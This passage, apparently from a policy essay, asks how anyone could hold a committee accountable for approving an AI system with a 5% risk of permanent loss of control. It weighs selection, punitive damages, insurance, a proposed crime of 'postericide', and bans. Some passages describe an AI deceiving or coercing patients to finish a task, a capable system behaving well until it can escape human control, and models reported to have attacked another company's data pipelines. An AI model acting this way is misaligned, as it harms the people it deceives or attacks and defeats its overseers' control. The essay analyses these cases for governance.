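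The lack of punishment for jurors, central bankers and Supreme Court justices is deliberate. A juror who feared prison for the wrong verdict could not judge freely. A central banker who hoped for reappointment might cut interest rates to please a government before an election. Keohane describes the Supreme Court as a trustee of the public good when it strikes down a law, because it is defending established principles even against a hostile public. Treating the Court as the public's agent would ignore that purpose.

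Published reasons cannot be what makes all three acceptable, because juries do not give reasons, and Athenian juries didn't either. Pasquino (2011) describes in *The Nature and Limits of the Majority Principle* how Athens drew large numbers of jurors by lot before each trial, and how they voted in secret with small bronze disks. According to *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026), ordinary citizens were formally unaccountable in classical Athens and, in a modified form, still are in modern democracies. Nobody could punish the Athenian jurors who condemned Socrates to death in 399 BC for their verdict.

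Juries are acceptable largely because their remit is narrow. They decide one case, on evidence that both sides have contested, and then disband. The Supreme Court can rule only on disputes that somebody brings to it, and the European Central Bank's main task is to keep prices stable. A narrow remit is reassuring because it limits the damage a bad decision can do. Even the jury that sentenced Socrates to death did not destroy Athens. The committee's remit is narrow in one sense, since it answers a single yes-or-no question, but its decision puts everyone at risk.

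The ten committee members could still give reasons, and better ones than most courts give. Mansbridge cites Supreme Court opinions as an example of pure narrative accountability, because the justices deliberate in secret and then publish their reasons. Those reasons still matter long after the judgment because later judges can find mistakes in them. In 1896 the Court upheld racial segregation on trains, with one justice dissenting, and in 1954 it rejected the same doctrine for schools. The committee's reasons could help a critic before the vote, but after a disastrous approval nobody could use them to put anything right.

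Appeals could also still be possible, but only before a decision takes effect. Parliament could, for example, delay each approval by six months and let a separate body cancel it during that time. This would guard against carelessness or corruption among the ten, but it would do less to prevent errors that both bodies made, such as relying on the same mistaken forecast.

Replacing the committee's members over time would not be a useful check, because their successors would inherit a system they could not change. When justices die or retire, or central bankers' terms end, their successors can gradually change course even if nobody is ever dismissed. Keohane argues that constitutions need enough accountability in the system as a whole, which leaves room for some unaccountable parts. His argument fits the Supreme Court, because legislatures, voters and later justices can all respond to it, but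 a wrong decision by the ten could disable the whole system.

The comparison with judges does support giving a well-chosen committee the power to refuse. A constitutional court mostly prevents things, and Pasquino notes that people have asked since Montesquieu whether a power to prevent is the same as a power to act. The ten resemble a court that has struck down a law only if they say no, in which case others can return to the question later.

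### Selection needs correction

The main objection is that selection depends on being able to remove people. Nobody chooses well every time, so voters, employers and patients often learn whom they can trust by trying someone and replacing them if they are disappointed.

Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, model this process mathematically. Some politicians are good and always make an effort. The rest are opportunists, who enjoy office but would rather not work. In each period, a voter sees how the officeholder has performed and either keeps him or replaces him with a random newcomer. Performance is only a rough guide to effort because it also depends on luck.

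The long-run results depend on how easy it is to discipline opportunists. If opportunists strongly dislike effort, performance is a poor guide to effort, or politicians care little about the future, voters cannot keep opportunists working all the time. The long-run result then depends on selection. In every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by acting differently), each opportunist who takes office eventually loses it, and voters end up with a good politician whom they keep permanently. If discipline is easier, opportunists may work hard from the start. But in other equilibria some officeholders shirk even in the long run, because voters sometimes dismiss people with good records, which weakens the incentive to earn one. This supports Mansbridge's complaint that democracies can have too much turnover.

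However, the result in favor of selection holds only in the long run. Suppose one politician in five is good. If the game has only one decision, an opportunist has no future in office to protect, so he shirks, and the voters have a 20% chance of a good result. In the full model, this chance rises only because voters can watch politicians and replace them. Voters choosing the ten would have to get it right the first time, with only the information they had at the start.

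Mansbridge says that voters must be able to remove gyroscopic representatives fairly easily, and that some monitoring and sanctioning is needed to keep a system based on integrity from breaking down. She prefers a "fire-alarm" approach, in which citizens report wrongdoing when they come across it, to constant monitoring. But these reports are useful only if they come while at least some of the harm can still be prevented. People who say that selection is enough for an irreversible decision therefore go further than Mansbridge does.

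Another objection is that the public has not selected the leaders of AI companies. In Fearon's terms, chief executives answer to their boards, and boards to stockholders. Boards and stockholders may have chosen well for their own purposes, such as raising money or hiring talented engineers, but that is no evidence that the executives have good judgement about other people's survival. *Measuring representation*, a reply to Mansbridge, points out that her model presupposes that democratic representation is mainly a matter of getting the right people, with the right motives, into politics. Nobody has tried to select the executives among the ten in this way.

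The executives have partly selected themselves, which may make matters worse. Someone who considered a 5% risk of permanent loss of control intolerable would be less likely to found a company that might create that risk, and more likely to resign from one. The people left at the top would tend to be those who found the risk easiest to accept. A parliament could avoid this by choosing other people, or by including candidates who had turned down such work, but outsiders would then have to judge the companies' technical claims.

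### Track records on smaller decisions

A supporter can reply that the ten would be carefully chosen. Hospitals do not let new surgeons begin with heart transplants, and airlines promote captains who have flown safely for years. Similarly, parliament could choose people with long records of smaller decisions, and check how they handled warnings, admitted mistakes and treated those who disagreed with them. People would be watched, and replaced if necessary, during that earlier period, when mistakes could still be corrected.

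This reply is partly convincing. Suppose half the candidates are trustworthy and always decide carefully, while the other half are careless one time in ten. If a candidate has made 20 careful decisions in a row, the probability that she is trustworthy rises from 50% to about 89%. Most voters know much less about the people they elect.

But the calculation assumes that untrustworthy people reveal themselves through their earlier decisions. If they can lose their jobs for carelessness, they have good reason to be careful until they face the decision that nobody can punish. In the extreme case, they make no bad decisions before then, and a record of 20 good decisions leaves the probability that a candidate is trustworthy at 50%. The most informative record is of what a candidate did when she thought nobody was watching, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Strict supervision makes it even harder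 to obtain because good and bad candidates end up with the same record.

Twenty decisions are also weak evidence about rare errors. A well-meaning group that makes a terrible misjudgement one time in twenty has a 36% chance of getting through 20 decisions without one. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 59 decisions without such an error, all about as difficult as the one that mattered.

No earlier decision would be very like the committee's. An executive might have built an excellent record by launching a dozen AI models early, watching for faults and fixing them quickly. That approach is sensible when mistakes can be fixed, but it would be wrong for a decision that allowed no fixes, and no one could tell from her record whether she was able to drop the habit.

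## The view that decision-makers should answer for the risk, not the outcome

Even well-chosen people can judge badly, and nobody could hold the ten to account after a permanent loss of control. But parliament and the courts still exist on the day they vote. Some lawyers and philosophers therefore want to judge people for the danger they create, whether or not harm follows. Drunk driving, for example, is already a crime even if the driver hits nobody, and the police can arrest him on the way home. On this view, the ten could face damages, a fine or prison for exposing everyone to a 5% chance of disaster.

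### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a self-interested decision-maker if

penalty × chance of detection × chance that a forum survives > gain.

The gain is whatever he expects to get from the decision, minus what he would lose in the disaster himself.

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a dangerous practice, and investigators have a 50% chance of discovering it. If a court can try the case at once, any fine above $2 billion is enough to deter the company. Now suppose the practice has a 5% chance of destroying every court, and the trial has to wait until everyone knows the result. The fine must then exceed about $2.1 billion. But if the company owes the fine only when the disaster happens, no court would survive to impose it, so no fine is large enough.

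A court can therefore wait for the result and still deter people, as long as it punishes those whose gambles succeeded. But by then they may be rich and popular, which makes them hard to punish.

### How survivors judge gambles

Suppose two AI companies have equally good systems. One releases its system immediately, with a 5% risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The other first spends a year on tests that reduce this risk to 0.1%. Because the catastrophe would leave no survivors, anyone who later compares the companies will see two systems that worked, one of which arrived a year earlier. Customers and investors will reward the first company, and competitors will copy it.

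Ordinary accidents eventually expose reckless people. If a builder cuts corners, some of his bridges fall down, and people can compare his record with those of other builders. Nobody can make this comparison after a catastrophe that destroys every forum that could hold a company to account, and until then reckless and careful companies have the same perfect record.

A single success is also very weak evidence that the risk was small. If a court initially thinks the risk was equally likely to have been 5% or 0.1%, a success lowers the probability that it was 5% only from 50% to about 49%. A fair forum would therefore ignore the result and ask what the decision-makers knew, or should have known, when they decided. This is easier before the result is known, because the judges are not yet enjoying the benefits.

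### Companies that cannot pay

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities: liability, where victims sue after an accident, and regulation, where an authority sets safety rules beforehand. Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

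The threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to use what they know about their risks, so liability works well when they understand those risks better than officials do, but badly when they could not pay or would never be sued. Both conditions apply to advanced AI, because its developers know more about the risks than any ministry, but the worst harms would exceed their assets and might leave no court to hear a claim. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

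Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined how people behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. A person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has. He will therefore do too many dangerous things and take too little care when he does them.

In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $200 million in assets runs a nuclear plant where a serious accident would cost $1 billion. Better training would cost $5 million and reduce the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%, so it is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected harm. But if the utility has to pay for every accident, up to the limit of its assets, the training saves it only 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, so it does not train its staff.

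Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they were careless. The utility could then avoid all liability by spending $5 million on the training. Without the training, it would face an expected payment of $6 million (3% of its $200 million), so the training is worth buying. Judging the utility's conduct therefore gives it a stronger incentive than charging it for the damage. But if the utility had only $100 million, it would skip the training under either rule.

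Very large claims do arise in practice. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* discusses Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, which went bankrupt facing at least $40 trillion of potential claims, more than the United States produces in a year. Accident victims also rank behind secured creditors such as banks in bankruptcy, so they may not get even what the company has left.

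Gabriel Weil, another law professor, applies the point to AI in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The developer therefore has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that level.

### Charging small accidents for large risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual losses, to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes a small accident in a way that suggests it could have caused far more harm, its developer would also pay for that larger risk.

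In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil describes an AI system that is running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been confident of that when it released a system that would deceive people to complete a task. If the release carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would charge the developer a millionth of the value extinction would destroy.

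Suppose a practice has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion. A court can award damages for that risk only if the minor accident happens, which it does one time in ten, so the punitive damages must be $100 billion.

Weil's general formula for the punitive damages in one case is

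S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, here $10 billion. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's actual loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total loss of this ordinary kind that the developer should have expected. If the minor accident does $200 million of damage to one plaintiff, C<sub>P</sub> is $200 million and C<sub>T</sub> is 10% of that, or $20 million. Dividing C<sub>P</sub> by C<sub>T</sub> gives 10, and multiplying by N gives $100 billion again.

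The last term adjusts for how closely an accident is related to the catastrophe. E<sub>P</sub> is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity for all the ordinary harms the system might do. If precautions that halve the accident's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. A system that deceived patients would therefore cost its developer much more than one that miscalculated a dose, even if both made the same number of people ill.

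The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler rule, in which a fixed formula raises damages with the number of warning signs present from a checklist. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil called Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary and said many of the signs were matters of degree. Weil's own formula is closer to what matters, but its terms are much harder to estimate.

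American law would have to change before any court could make such an award. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the plaintiff's actual losses. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be lawful, and the ratio in the example is 500 to 1.

Punitive damages are meant to deter companies from risking harm they could not pay for, but a company may be unable to pay the punitive damages either. If the company has $50 billion, it can pay only half of the $100 billion. Its expected payment is 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion, so it would go ahead for any larger gain, even though the practice exposes other people to an expected loss of at least $10 billion.

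### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance could close this gap. A policy covering the whole $100 billion would cost about $10 billion at a fair price, because the insurer would expect to pay out one time in ten. A company with $50 billion could afford this, and would continue the practice only if the gain exceeded the premium.

Companies will not buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of his premium on losses he would never have had to bear. Compulsory insurance makes companies consider the full cost of a dangerous activity, but its effect on how carefully they carry it out depends on whether insurers can check their precautions. Insurers that can do so can charge careful companies less. Otherwise, an insured company has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which has its own assets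 to lose.

In 2024 Weil told Filan that insurance policies usually covered at most about $10 billion, a tenth of what the example requires. Harvard College (2026) later announced a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers, however, have been pulling back from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a stronger market.

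Even a willing insurer would charge almost nothing to cover human extinction, because nobody could make a claim. Premiums can reflect that risk only if courts award very large punitive damages for smaller accidents, as Weil proposes. But some states, including California and New York, generally do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so they would have to change this rule too.

A company could instead post a bond, which is money it deposits in advance and loses if something goes wrong. Mining companies often have to do this before they dig. A bond stops a company from spending the money or moving it abroad before anyone can claim it, but it doesn't increase the amount the company can pay, so requiring a bond of $100 billion would exclude the company with $50 billion.

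Shavell (2005) points out a similar disadvantage of minimum asset requirements, which can exclude people who ought to be allowed to take part. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would keep out operators who would gladly pay the $100,000. Excluding them is a serious drawback for chemical plants, but it matters less for an activity that could kill everyone.

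Smaller payments would be enough if something more common than an accident triggered them. In the example, every payment in the table has an expected value of $10 billion.

| Event that triggers the payment | Chance | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe | 0.1% | $10 trillion, with perhaps nobody to collect it |
| The minor accident | 10% | $100 billion |
| An inspection that discovers the practice | 50% | $20 billion |
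| The start of the practice | 100% | $10 billion |

The company could afford to lose a $20 billion bond after an inspection, or pay a $10 billion fee at the start. But in either case the authority would have to estimate the risk before any accident revealed it. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, opposes a similar tax on AI for this reason. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

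These payments are possible only because the risk is small. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing regulations, which puts the lives of eight billion people at $80 quadrillion. At that value, the price of a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be $80 billion. The price of a 5% chance would be $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times what the world produces in a year. If the committee's disaster killed everyone, no fine, insurance policy or bond could cover it. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too little money to be deterred by losing it.

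### Endangering humanity as a crime

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist McKinnon proposes a new international crime called "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Under this definition, prosecutors could bring charges even if no one had died.

To commit postericide, a person must create or worsen what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. She compares this to drunk driving. Prosecutors don't have to show that a particular driver was about to hit someone, only that his blood alcohol was over the legal limit. That limit is based on evidence about how often people at that level kill someone, and on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

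The accused must also have acted intentionally or recklessly. People are reckless if they knowingly impose an unacceptable danger on others. The crime must include recklessness because hardly anyone wants to destroy humanity. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of "omnicide" that covers only intentional destruction. The ten would be innocent of omnicide because they hope the system will work, but they might be guilty of postericide because they know about the 5%.

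McKinnon bases her case on security rather than on the badness of extinction itself. She argues that people need security to enjoy any of their rights, and that an extinction mechanism takes it away from everyone, including those not yet born. The conduct therefore belongs with the other grave crimes for which international law can override a state's sovereignty. This would matter for the ten because their own parliament's approval might not protect them.

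She also draws on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that a person is always responsible *as* something, *for* something and *to* someone. On her account, people who endanger humanity are responsible as members of a worldwide political community, both to everyone else alive now and to later generations, so present courts would be acting partly for people who can never appear in them.

International criminal law already treats torture as an offence whatever its outcome, but it has no crime of endangerment, and its existing crimes require intention. McKinnon accepts that she has not settled what excuses should count, how to assign a group's guilt to individuals, or what the punishment should be. Prosecutions would also need a court, and neither the United States nor China, where the leading AI companies are, has joined the International Criminal Court.

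McKinnon's definition might not cover the committee's decision. A system that people could never control again might keep them alive and comfortable but powerless, which would destroy accountability without bringing humanity near extinction. McKinnon mentions that a tyrannical world government could also damage human security on a global scale, but she treats near extinction as a separate case. A law for the ten would also have to cover permanent loss of control.

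### Disagreement about the size of the risk

In the worked example, the right award depends on the 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 0.001%, it would be $1 billion, and if the chance were 1%, it would be $1 trillion. Respected experts disagree about the risks of AI by at least this much.

Weil replies that a jury would decide how risky a reasonable company would have thought this system was at the time, given the information this company had or should have had. It wouldn't have to decide how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Company evaluations and expert witnesses would help the jury. Mistakes wouldn't matter much if juries were too harsh about as often as they were too lenient, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

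But this averaging fails when a company can't pay the larger awards. Suppose half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half $190 billion. The average award is the correct $100 billion, but a company with $50 billion would pay only $30 billion on average, compared with $50 billion if every jury awarded $100 billion. Unbiased mistakes therefore weaken deterrence for any company that could pay more than the smaller award but less than the larger one.

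Weil also argues that regulators need to know even more than juries, because they must decide both how large a risk is and what companies should do about it. This is a good argument against detailed safety rules, but a parliament that forbade the ten to proceed would not need to know how to make the system safe.

McKinnon tries to avoid exact probabilities. She follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks people should stop arguing about numbers when the possible loss is massive, its likelihood is significant and prevention is not too expensive. However, Shue counts a likelihood as significant only if people understand how the loss would happen and the conditions for it are building up. Climate change meets this test better than AI does. McKinnon puts AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory.

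A crime of recklessness might also encourage people not to find out about risks. Members who never asked for a forecast would not know about the 5%, so they might not be reckless. Weil's test is better here because it includes what a developer should have known.

### Punishing people who did no harm

Another objection is that punishing the ten would be unfair if nobody got hurt. The usual answer is that luck does not change what they did. If two people drive home equally drunk and one hits a child, both took the same risk, and one was unlucky. Many legal systems punish the driver who hit the child more, but few people think the other should go free.

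Drunk driving is an easy case because it has almost no benefits, whereas the ten's decision could bring very large ones. An ambulance driver who runs a red light is a closer comparison, since a court would have to weigh the patient's life against the danger to other people. By the same reasoning, a court could acquit decision-makers who took a small risk for a very good reason, though a 5% risk of losing control forever would need an extraordinary reason.

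Weil's scheme handles benefits more neatly than a criminal trial does. It makes developers pay for the danger they create and lets them decide whether to proceed, so a project that is worth the risk can still go ahead. But a rich enough company could then buy the right to endanger everyone else. People who think power is legitimate only while others can remove those who hold it would reject this arrangement, however high the price. McKinnon's scheme treats the danger as a wrong, so a company can't buy permission to create it.

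### Catastrophes that come without a warning

Weil's method needs an accident that is serious enough to bring a lawsuit but not so serious that it prevents one. If the chance of such an accident in the example were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $10 trillion, as much as the catastrophe itself would cost. If there were no chance of one, the court would never have a case in which to award damages.

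This is a particular problem for AI because the most dangerous systems could be the least likely to produce a warning. The system in the clinical trial revealed its faults because it misbehaved when the stakes were low. Weil suggests that such a system might have narrow goals, short time horizons or a poor understanding of its situation. A more capable system with the goal of escaping human control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed.

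Companies might also prevent the minor accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the danger. If such an accident costs $100 billion, a developer could train its system to avoid embarrassing behaviour that people would notice, and leave the underlying fault in place. Weil's formula is meant to prevent this by charging most for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. But developers would know in advance which accidents these were, and would have more reason to hide them. McKinnon similarly worries that rich and powerful people might go to great lengths to conceal postericide.

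Postericide doesn't depend on an accident, so prosecutors could act without a warning if they knew what was happening inside a company. But neither approach helps when everyone honestly and reasonably, but mistakenly, believes that a system is safe. Weil told Filan that no policy short of an outright ban would solve that case.

The first half of Weil's problem, at least, is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a combination of its models had attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that three state lawmakers called it a "warning shot". Weil wants courts to use this kind of accident. A jury would start with Hugging Face's own losses, then have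 to decide how much worse the outcome could have been.

### Proposals in Congress

Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until Congress passed proper regulation. Liability has since become popular in Washington, but in a weaker form than Weil wants.

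In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue in federal court when an AI system harms them. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could be liable for defective designs or for failing to warn users. A business that merely uses a system could ask the court to drop it from the case, but only if the developer is available and solvent. The bill therefore addresses developers that cannot pay only by letting the victim sue the business that used the system.

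Senator Marsha Blackburn released a much longer draft, the Trump America AI Act, in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains that developers would face claims for physical, financial and psychological harm, and that contracts could not unreasonably limit their liability. By 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one as law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

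After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wanted to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

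The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law, but legal experts in Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) doubt that it is strong enough. They note that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by rogue AI agents or how careful developers have to be.

These liability proposals mainly concern harm an AI system has already done. They would make it easier for victims to recover their losses, but a company whose practice carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would owe nothing for the risk itself. Two other proposals would apply before harm occurs. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced after the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI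 companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. An official who learned of the committee's 5% could use that blocking power to stop the system before it harmed anyone.

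## The view that no one may take a decision that could leave nobody to judge it

A government that can block an AI system can also approve it, so officials would still have to decide whether a 5% risk was acceptable. On a stricter view, nobody may make that decision. If an action could leave nobody to judge it, companies, governments and voters in a referendum must all refuse it, however well the public chose the ten and however much the ten would pay for the danger. The view that power must be removable could leave the ten with no right to choose either way, whereas under a prohibition they would know to vote against the action.

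### What a statesman may gamble

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for such a rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought older ethics dealt mainly with people who lived near one another and with consequences that soon became visible. Modern technology lets people change the conditions of life for everyone, and their power to do so grows faster than their ability to predict the results.

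Jonas accepted that all action is partly a gamble, often with other people's interests. Anyone who drives to work puts strangers at slight risk. But he thought it wrong to stake everything others have for gain. He made an exception for a statesman whose country faces destruction or enslavement, who may go to war even if defeat would destroy the nation. Such a leader is trying to prevent a supreme evil, which people cannot live with. Jonas did not allow the same risk to win a supreme good, because people can live without it.

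The exception does not cover risks to humanity as a whole. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes the book's rule that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas thought an individual's right to suicide was debatable, but that humanity certainly has no such right. The ten would therefore break his rule twice, by putting everyone at risk and by doing so in the hope of cures and prosperity, which are goods rather than protection from an evil.

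The word "essence" extends the rule to a case that McKinnon's crime of postericide might miss, in which people stay alive and comfortable but permanently lose control of their future. Jonas argued that if later generations did not protest at losing their dignity, this would be "the gravest accusation", because we could have shaped their wishes. By that reasoning, people's contentment under an AI system would not excuse those who installed it.

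Jonas also proposed a "heuristics of fear". He argued that people should work to imagine the distant consequences of a technology and let themselves be moved by them. He thought that when forecasts conflict, people should heed the forecast of catastrophe. He added that it is unjust to mock prophets of doom when the doom doesn't come, because they were trying to prevent it.

The weakest part of the book is its foundation. Jonas wanted to derive the duty from nature, arguing that living things have purposes, that having purposes is good, and that human beings must therefore protect the life that made them possible. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, objects that this requires a rational metaphysics which Jonas never established. Many people who accept the rule would not accept this derivation, but they hardly need it. They can base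 the rule on the principle that a gambler should not bet what belongs to other people, applied to the largest possible stake.

### What the living owe to later citizens

A political argument reaches much the same conclusion. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, starts from what he calls presentism, the bias of democracies towards the living. It arises because voters prefer benefits soon and politicians want results before the next election. Giving more people the vote does not correct this, since the people who lose most do not exist yet.

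Thompson argues that the less we know about what future generations will want, the more reason we have to protect their ability to decide, although this uncertainty is usually given as an excuse for ignoring them. We can't be sure that people in two hundred years will care about national parks, but we can assume that they will need some way of deciding together what they care about. He concludes that the living are trustees of the democratic process, though not of everything that might be good for later generations.

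Thompson's duty also avoids the non-identity problem, a puzzle about future people, because it does not depend on harm to any particular person. A large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. People who grow up under a bad energy policy cannot say that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

He takes his standard from John Locke, who thought people could claim land as their own if they left "enough and as good" for others. Each generation should likewise leave its successors at least as much control over their collective decisions as it has itself. A more demanding version would require it to leave them as much control as possible without reducing its own. The committee's gamble could violate even the less demanding version, since a permanent loss of control would leave later citizens with no democratic process.

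Thompson suggests institutions much milder than a prohibition. A commission or citizens' assembly, modelled loosely on the tribunes of ancient Rome, could temporarily stop government actions that threatened future democracy, but only a court could overrule them. Governments would also have to publish "posterity impact statements" for such actions, showing that the actions were necessary to carry out current citizens' will and that no less restrictive method was available at reasonable cost. The ten would struggle to show this if there were a slower, safer route to the same benefits.

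Thompson's argument leads to a prohibition only if we add that a trustee may not risk the whole trust. The law of trusts supports this addition. A trustee who bets a child's entire inheritance on one horse has failed in his duty, even if the odds are good and the horse wins.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* turned this kind of argument into a political demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project.

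People with little else in common signed the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who made modern AI possible. The count on the statement's website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed through the campaign group Ekō. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' polling, in which 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That is remarkably little support for the status quo, though campaigners' polls deserve some caution and it is easier to agree with a statement than to accept the drawbacks of a ban.

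Of the two conditions, scientific consensus concerns whether the system is safe, and public support concerns who may authorize it. The word "controllably" matters most for accountability, because people who can still control a system can also question and remove whoever approved it.

The signatories ask for less than Jonas did. Under his rule, no vote could authorize a known 5% risk to humanity. A broad majority of scientists could be wrong, and the statement does not specify how much risk is compatible with "safely" or who would decide that the conditions had been met. Whoever decided would be in the same position as the ten, since a mistake could leave nobody to judge them. A conditional ban therefore postpones the accountability gap without closing it, though the later decision-makers should face a smaller risk and know more about it.

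### The complaint that nobody consented

Other critics object mainly to how the race towards superintelligence began. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". The philosopher Émile Torres goes further in the title of *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026). Several nonprofits went to court in November 2026 to stop development of the most advanced models.

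In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely writes that "no one voted for this" and argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic, the company that Amodei runs, once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide its AI model, Claude. Lovely objects that the company decided what to do with their answers and asked them only how they would change the AI, not whether it should exist.

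Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In September 2026 he told CBS that elected governments might exercise some kind of joint oversight, which would take years to arrange. But he has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, the oversight will come too late to affect the most important decision.

Lovely also believes that no public would vote for the project. This is a guess, since nobody has held such a vote, but the poll supports it. If a public did vote for it, a critic who objects only to the lack of consent would have to drop the objection. A supporter of prohibition could still object for the reason Offe gave in the disputes over nuclear power, that a majority may not gamble with the survival of the people it outvotes.

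The complaint about consent also applies to a ban. A woman dying of cancer might gladly accept a 5% risk to everyone for a chance of a cure, and she has not agreed to wait. Supporters of a ban therefore can't claim everyone's consent. They can say only that she could still campaign to change the policy, which is little help if she has six months to live.

### What waiting is worth

One argument for delay doesn't depend on an absolute rule. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions to develop natural areas that nobody could restore afterwards. If people preserve a forest this year, they can still clear it next year, when they may know more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest whose plants may contain valuable genetic information, while the value of the crops that could replace it is easy to predict.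 A developer who compares only the average benefits of clearing and preserving leaves out the value of learning more before deciding.

The same reasoning applies to a powerful AI system. Suppose building it has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30, and never building it is worth 0. The developers can also wait a year, which lowers the value of any outcome by 1, and then build the system if it still seems wise.

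| Choice | If the system is safe (80%) | If it is unsafe (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +10 | −30 | +2 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, and build only if it is safe | +9 | −1 | +7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | +9 | −31 | +1 |

Building now looks better than never building, but waiting and learning is worth 5 more than building now, because the developers avoid the disaster and keep nearly all of the benefit. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value.

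The developers do not have to be sure of learning anything. If *q* is the chance that a year's research reveals whether the system is safe, the expected value of waiting is

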